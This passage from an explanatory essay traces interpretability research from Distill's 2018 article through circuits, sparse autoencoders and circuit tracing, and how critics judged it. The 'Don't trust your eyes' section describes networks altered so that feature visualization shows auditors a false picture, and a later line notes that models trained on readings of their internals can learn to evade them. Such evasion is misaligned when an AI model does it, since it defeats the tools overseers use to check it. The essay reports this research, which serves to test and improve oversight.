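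The second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret had a small advantage over randomly chosen ones, but it was not significant. This is reassuring about the choice of examples in articles like those in Distill, though not about the pictures themselves.

A semantic dictionary normally shows one picture per channel. When Borowski and colleagues gave participants a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 65% with a feature visualization and 73% with a photograph. Even these figures may overstate how useful the pictures are, because participants chose between two photographs from the extremes of the channel's activation. The experimenters deliberately made the task easy to estimate the most that people could learn from the method. A user looking at an ordinary photograph will mostly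 see intermediate activations.

Defenders of feature visualization could reply with an example from 2017, a unit that may detect stripes rather than baseballs. Someone looking for baseballs could often choose the right photograph without knowing what the unit detects.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this defence in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They covered a square patch of a photograph in two places and asked people which patch changed a unit's activation more. Someone who knows what causes the unit to fire should be good at this. People chose correctly 68% of the time with feature visualizations and 60% with no reference images, so the visualizations helped. With photographs and other simple alternatives, they were correct 66% to 67% of the time. Feature visualizations therefore did not show the expected advantage,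 although photographs no longer outperformed them.

### Pictures that do not match the network's behaviour

A picture could also fail more badly, by showing something unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. To build networks in which this happens, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added circuitry that distinguishes ordinary photographs from the images that arise during optimization. The altered network processes photographs normally, but the optimizer produces whatever picture the researchers chose. An auditor who relied on feature visualization would then get a false account of the network.

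That requires someone to tamper with the network, which nobody had done to GoogLeNet. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images, which weakens the 2018 article's case more than the tampering does. Making pictures without a generative model ensures that their content activates the unit, but the unit may respond to photographs for other reasons. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization can be guaranteed to work only for a very small set of functions, which excludes neural networks in general. Like the theorem on attribution, this proof concerns guarantees and doesn't show how often the pictures are right in practice.

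Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) wrote in *VITAL* that older methods produce repetitive patterns and artifacts that people cannot recognize. Their optimizer tries to match the statistics of features that real images produce, and accounts for which features are relevant to the unit. They reported more understandable pictures across several network designs. However, a realistic detail in these pictures may come from the image statistics instead of from what the unit detects, a problem that Olah and colleagues had tried to avoid by working without a generative model.

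Random networks have also remained a useful control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a neuroscience study in which standard analyses of a dead salmon's brain scan found apparent responses to photographs. They describe how attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders (models trained to reconstruct activations from a few features in a large dictionary) and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. One such test for a semantic dictionary or a table of neuron groups would be to produce the same display from an untrained copy of GoogLeNet and see whether people also find it convincing.

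## How circuits research and histories of the field judged it

Olah and several of his co-authors kept working on image classifiers after 2018. They soon stopped explaining the classifiers one photograph at a time, and later moved from studying activations to studying the weights that produce them.

### From one photograph to a million

An activation grid describes a single photograph. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong, Schubert, Johnson and Olah wanted to give an overview of everything GoogLeNet had learned to detect. Their program records the column of activations at one random position in each of a million photographs. It arranges the columns on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divides the map into cells. For each cell, it averages the columns, makes a feature visualization of the average, and adds a label for the class that the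 average most supports.

The maps suggested some odd mistakes the network might make. One cell that favoured "great white shark" over "grey whale" resembled the red stitching on a baseball, apparently because the network used the same detector for stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, GoogLeNet's top classification became "great white shark".

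They then tried sets of ten such patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class, with patches of random noise as a control. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about two out of five images, or half when the researchers chose the best corner and size. This is better evidence than the 2018 figures offered, because the researchers used the pictures to make a prediction about photographs that could have failed. But not every comparison of classes yielded a patch that worked. The researchers also acknowledged that adversarial patches, which a program optimizes to fool a network, work far more reliably.

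The atlases did not fulfil the 2018 hope of comparing models. Maps of two slightly different networks reveal little about how the networks differ, and even maps of two layers in the same network place similar features in unrelated spots.

### Editing a game-playing agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied the 2018 article's combination of attribution and matrix factorization to a network that plays CoinRun. In this game, the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. The network takes in one small image at a time and outputs probabilities for its next action and an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin.

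Hilton and colleagues used integrated gradients to attribute this estimate to a hidden layer. They factorized the attributions from a few thousand game images together, so each group kept the same meaning across images, unlike the 2018 groups. The groups corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The display helped explain individual errors. In one failed level, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which has no memory, jumped too far. In another level, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

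These cases were hand-picked, so the researchers also tested the groups by editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights to remove the effect of one group's direction in the activations, and ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each version failed, by cause.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or multiple |
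|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Each edit mainly caused the failures expected from the group's label. The second edit also raised failures from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction. The edits only partly blinded the agent. When Hilton and colleagues made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20% of levels because of them, more than after the edit, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the display did not show.

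Other parts of the 2018 method did worse. Nothing the researchers tried made feature visualization produce more than clouds of colour beyond the first layer, so they used patches of real game images instead. Attributions also sometimes had puzzling signs, which Hilton and colleagues suspected were caused by correlated evidence. Suppose the end of a level, where a coin and a long wall both appear, should raise the estimate by 2 points. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The result is much the same, but in the second case the wall gets a negative attribution even though it appears where the estimate should rise. Correlated evidence could also explain the negative numbers for the dog and the cat.

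The experiment also suggested why GoogLeNet had been a good subject. Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to arise only when the training data is diverse enough. Two researchers rated the features of agents trained on different numbers of levels, and on average judged 20% interpretable after training on 100 levels and about 84% after 100,000. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven" because the ratings were subjective and the raters could sometimes guess which agent they were looking at.

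### From interfaces to weights

An attribution between two channels holds for one photograph, whereas the weights between them are the same for every photograph. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made these weights their main subject. They put forward three claims, which they deliberately stated in a strong and speculative form:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and correspond to directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer (often just one neuron).
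- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

Their best example was a family of curve detectors in GoogLeNet, each of which responds to curves in one orientation. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later detector fires when the earlier one finds a piece of curve at each point along it. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. A larger circuit handles dog heads facing left and right in separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to either direction.

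Circuits research still used feature visualization, but as one of seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. Olah and colleagues also looked at photographs that activated the neurons, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether the next detector in the family responded instead. They worked out the detection method from the weights, checked which later neurons used the result, and set weights by hand that largely reproduced the original detectors' behaviour. They still thought that optimized pictures establish a causal link, a view that later experiments weakened. The case for curve detectors still holds because most of it rests on other evidence.

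*Zoom In* also proposed judging a claim about a circuit by whether it predicts what happens when someone edits the weights, whereas the 2018 article had focused on what an interface would let a person see. Olah and colleagues accepted that such claims cover only a tiny part of a network. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, mostly from simple features that recurred in several image classifiers.

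"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) called polysemantic neurons a major challenge. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight combines 25 possible connections that a researcher has to untangle. The paper also reported a clue to how such neurons arise. One neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by looking for windows above wheels, and in the next layer the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

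### More features than neurons

Olah and colleagues called this superposition. Their explanation was that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, as long as the features rarely occur together.

For example, suppose three neurons detect beagles, boats and teapots, and each fires at 1 when its object appears. The network could represent a fourth feature, cars, by making all three fire at 0.6. A later neuron that adds the three activations receives 1.8 for a car and 1 for a beagle, boat or teapot alone, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the cars. The method fails if a beagle and a boat appear together, because the activations then add to 2, but that may be rare enough not to matter.

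In this network, no single neuron stands for cars, so a semantic dictionary has no entry for them. Neuron groups can capture combinations, but only a handful per photograph, which is far too few to list everything a layer might represent.

A sparse autoencoder learns one large list for all photographs. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained several on GoogLeNet. They approximate a column of activations x as

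x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here each d is the direction for one feature, each f is that feature's strength in this column, and b is a constant. This resembles the factorization behind neuron groups, but the directions are the same for every photograph, there are two to eight times as many features as neurons, and a penalty during training keeps most strengths at zero.

Gorton found new curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron covered. One neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into a detector for each, plus a third feature that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests the third was a fault of the autoencoder. Gorton presented these results as examples in an early report, without a systematic test.

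The study still used feature visualization, made with Lucent, along with photographs that activated each feature to different degrees. It also corrected its initial assumption that each feature would stay within one of the parallel branches that make up GoogLeNet's layers. Gorton had first trained autoencoders on one branch at a time, but training them on whole layers later revealed that many features were spread across branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work and ended by calling for dashboard interfaces that show all the features at once.

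### Attribution with checks

The 2018 formula, activation times gradient, gives a linear estimate of how far the score would fall if the neuron were switched off. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses nearly the same estimate for language models, but compares it with the effect of actually changing the activation.

The slow method, activation patching, starts with two prompts that differ in one detail, such as which of two people gives a bag to the other. A researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every activation. Nanda's shortcut estimates them all from three passes through the model:

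estimated effect = (activation in first run − activation in second run) × gradient in second run

If the first activation is zero, this is the 2018 formula with its sign reversed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, components called attention heads move information between tokens (words or pieces of words). Nanda estimated that, for a large version of GPT-2 and a 100-token prompt, the shortcut would make patching each head at each position about 30,000 times faster.

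In tests on the smallest GPT-2, the estimates matched real patching well for attention heads and most layers' outputs. They were poor for the first block of ordinary neurons and for the residual stream, the running total of every layer's output. A linear estimate works best for small changes, and these changes are large. Nanda therefore recommended using the method to find candidates to test by other means. The result shows that accuracy can depend heavily on which part of a network a researcher examines, though it does not show how accurate the 2018 figures were.

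*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combined learned features, linear attribution and an interactive display. Carter and Olah co-wrote it. The group worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer language model.

They trained a second network, related to a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's ordinary neurons using features that are mostly inactive. For each prompt, they held the model's attention patterns fixed and added corrections for whatever the second network failed to reproduce. This makes the direct effects between features linear, so one feature's contribution to another is its activation times a weight. The method avoids the path-dependence that worried Olah and colleagues in 2018, but it explains a substitute for the model. Without the corrections, the best substitute for the small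 model chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

The resulting attribution graph can have millions of connections. A program removes about 90% of the features while losing roughly 20% of the explained behaviour. A researcher then clicks through the rest and merges similar features by hand. As with neuron groups, merging makes the graph readable but loses detail.

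Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for 36 + 59, one pathway computes the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The pathway for size was mostly unaffected. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. The graphs' predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers later. The graphs also omit how the model computes its attention patterns, which in some prompts is the whole explanation.

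Anthropic released tools for making these graphs, and Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. These researchers have tested the graphs more widely than the 2018 authors tested their interfaces.

Research on attribution inside image classifiers has also continued separately. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ResNet-50, a later and deeper classifier. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each hidden channel contributed to the top answer for 50,000 images, and trained a sparse autoencoder to find channels that contribute together. The 2018 article had suggested factorizing attributions instead of activations, but the 2026 paper does not cite it.

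They tested their groups by removing channels. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in two groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across the 1,000 classes, groups based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than groups based on activations. This supports the 2018 view that a display of what a network detects should be combined with attribution.

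### Verdicts on the wider programme

Historians and critics of interpretability have mostly judged subjects broader than the 2018 article. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argued that explaining aspects of a system separately does not add up to understanding how it works. They recommended a research strategy used in the life sciences, the coordinated search for mechanisms, and their model case was Distill's work on image classifiers. Their argument supports moving from single displays to circuits, but does not establish that any particular picture or attribution is accurate.

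In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe examined the label "mechanistic interpretability" and the division in the field behind it. They argued that the label can refer to a kind of causal explanation, but often just identifies work by a particular group of researchers, separate from an older community that studied the insides of language models.

Tilman Räuker and colleagues surveyed more than 300 works on the internals of neural networks in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022). They criticized weak evaluation across the field and called for benchmarks and for tools that help engineers find faults. Stephen Casper, one of the survey's authors, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023) that the research had produced little of practical use. The tests with baseballs and buzzsaws are only a partial answer, because they confirmed some predictions but did not show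 that the displays find faults better than simpler methods. The most ambitious use proposed in 2018 also remains unsettled, since models trained on readings of their internals can learn to evade those readings.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the programme more broadly in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They listed methods that had raised hopes and then disappointed, including feature visualization, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, and argued that systems this complex may not reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. The list is a fair warning about early enthusiasm, but feature visualization had not been abandoned, since Gorton was still using it in 2024.

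Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described much of the same history as progress in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). In his account, the early search for meaningful neurons in image classifiers led to the discovery of superposition, and then to sparse autoencoders and circuits in language models. His company funds this research, so he is not a neutral judge. He did not claim the problem was solved, and Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* repeats his warning that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities.

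### What became of Distill

Distill, the journal that published the article, stopped accepting new work before most of these judgments appeared. On July 2, 2021, it announced a one-year hiatus that it said might last indefinitely (Distill, 2021). In 2018 its editors believed the journal helped the community mainly by making unconventional research respectable. By 2021 they no longer thought this worked. In their view, open-minded institutions took good interactive articles seriously wherever they appeared, and publication in a journal did not persuade the others.

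The editors had also concluded that the main obstacle was the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that such articles require. They were volunteers, and several had burned out. Critics had complained that Distill published too many articles by its own editors, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" was such an article. The editors thought these articles were valuable, but admitted that they had held some back to avoid appearing corrupt.

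Distill recommended that most authors publish interactive articles on their own websites. Anthropic's interpretability team does this with its Transformer Circuits Thread, where *Circuit Tracing* appeared with clickable graphs.
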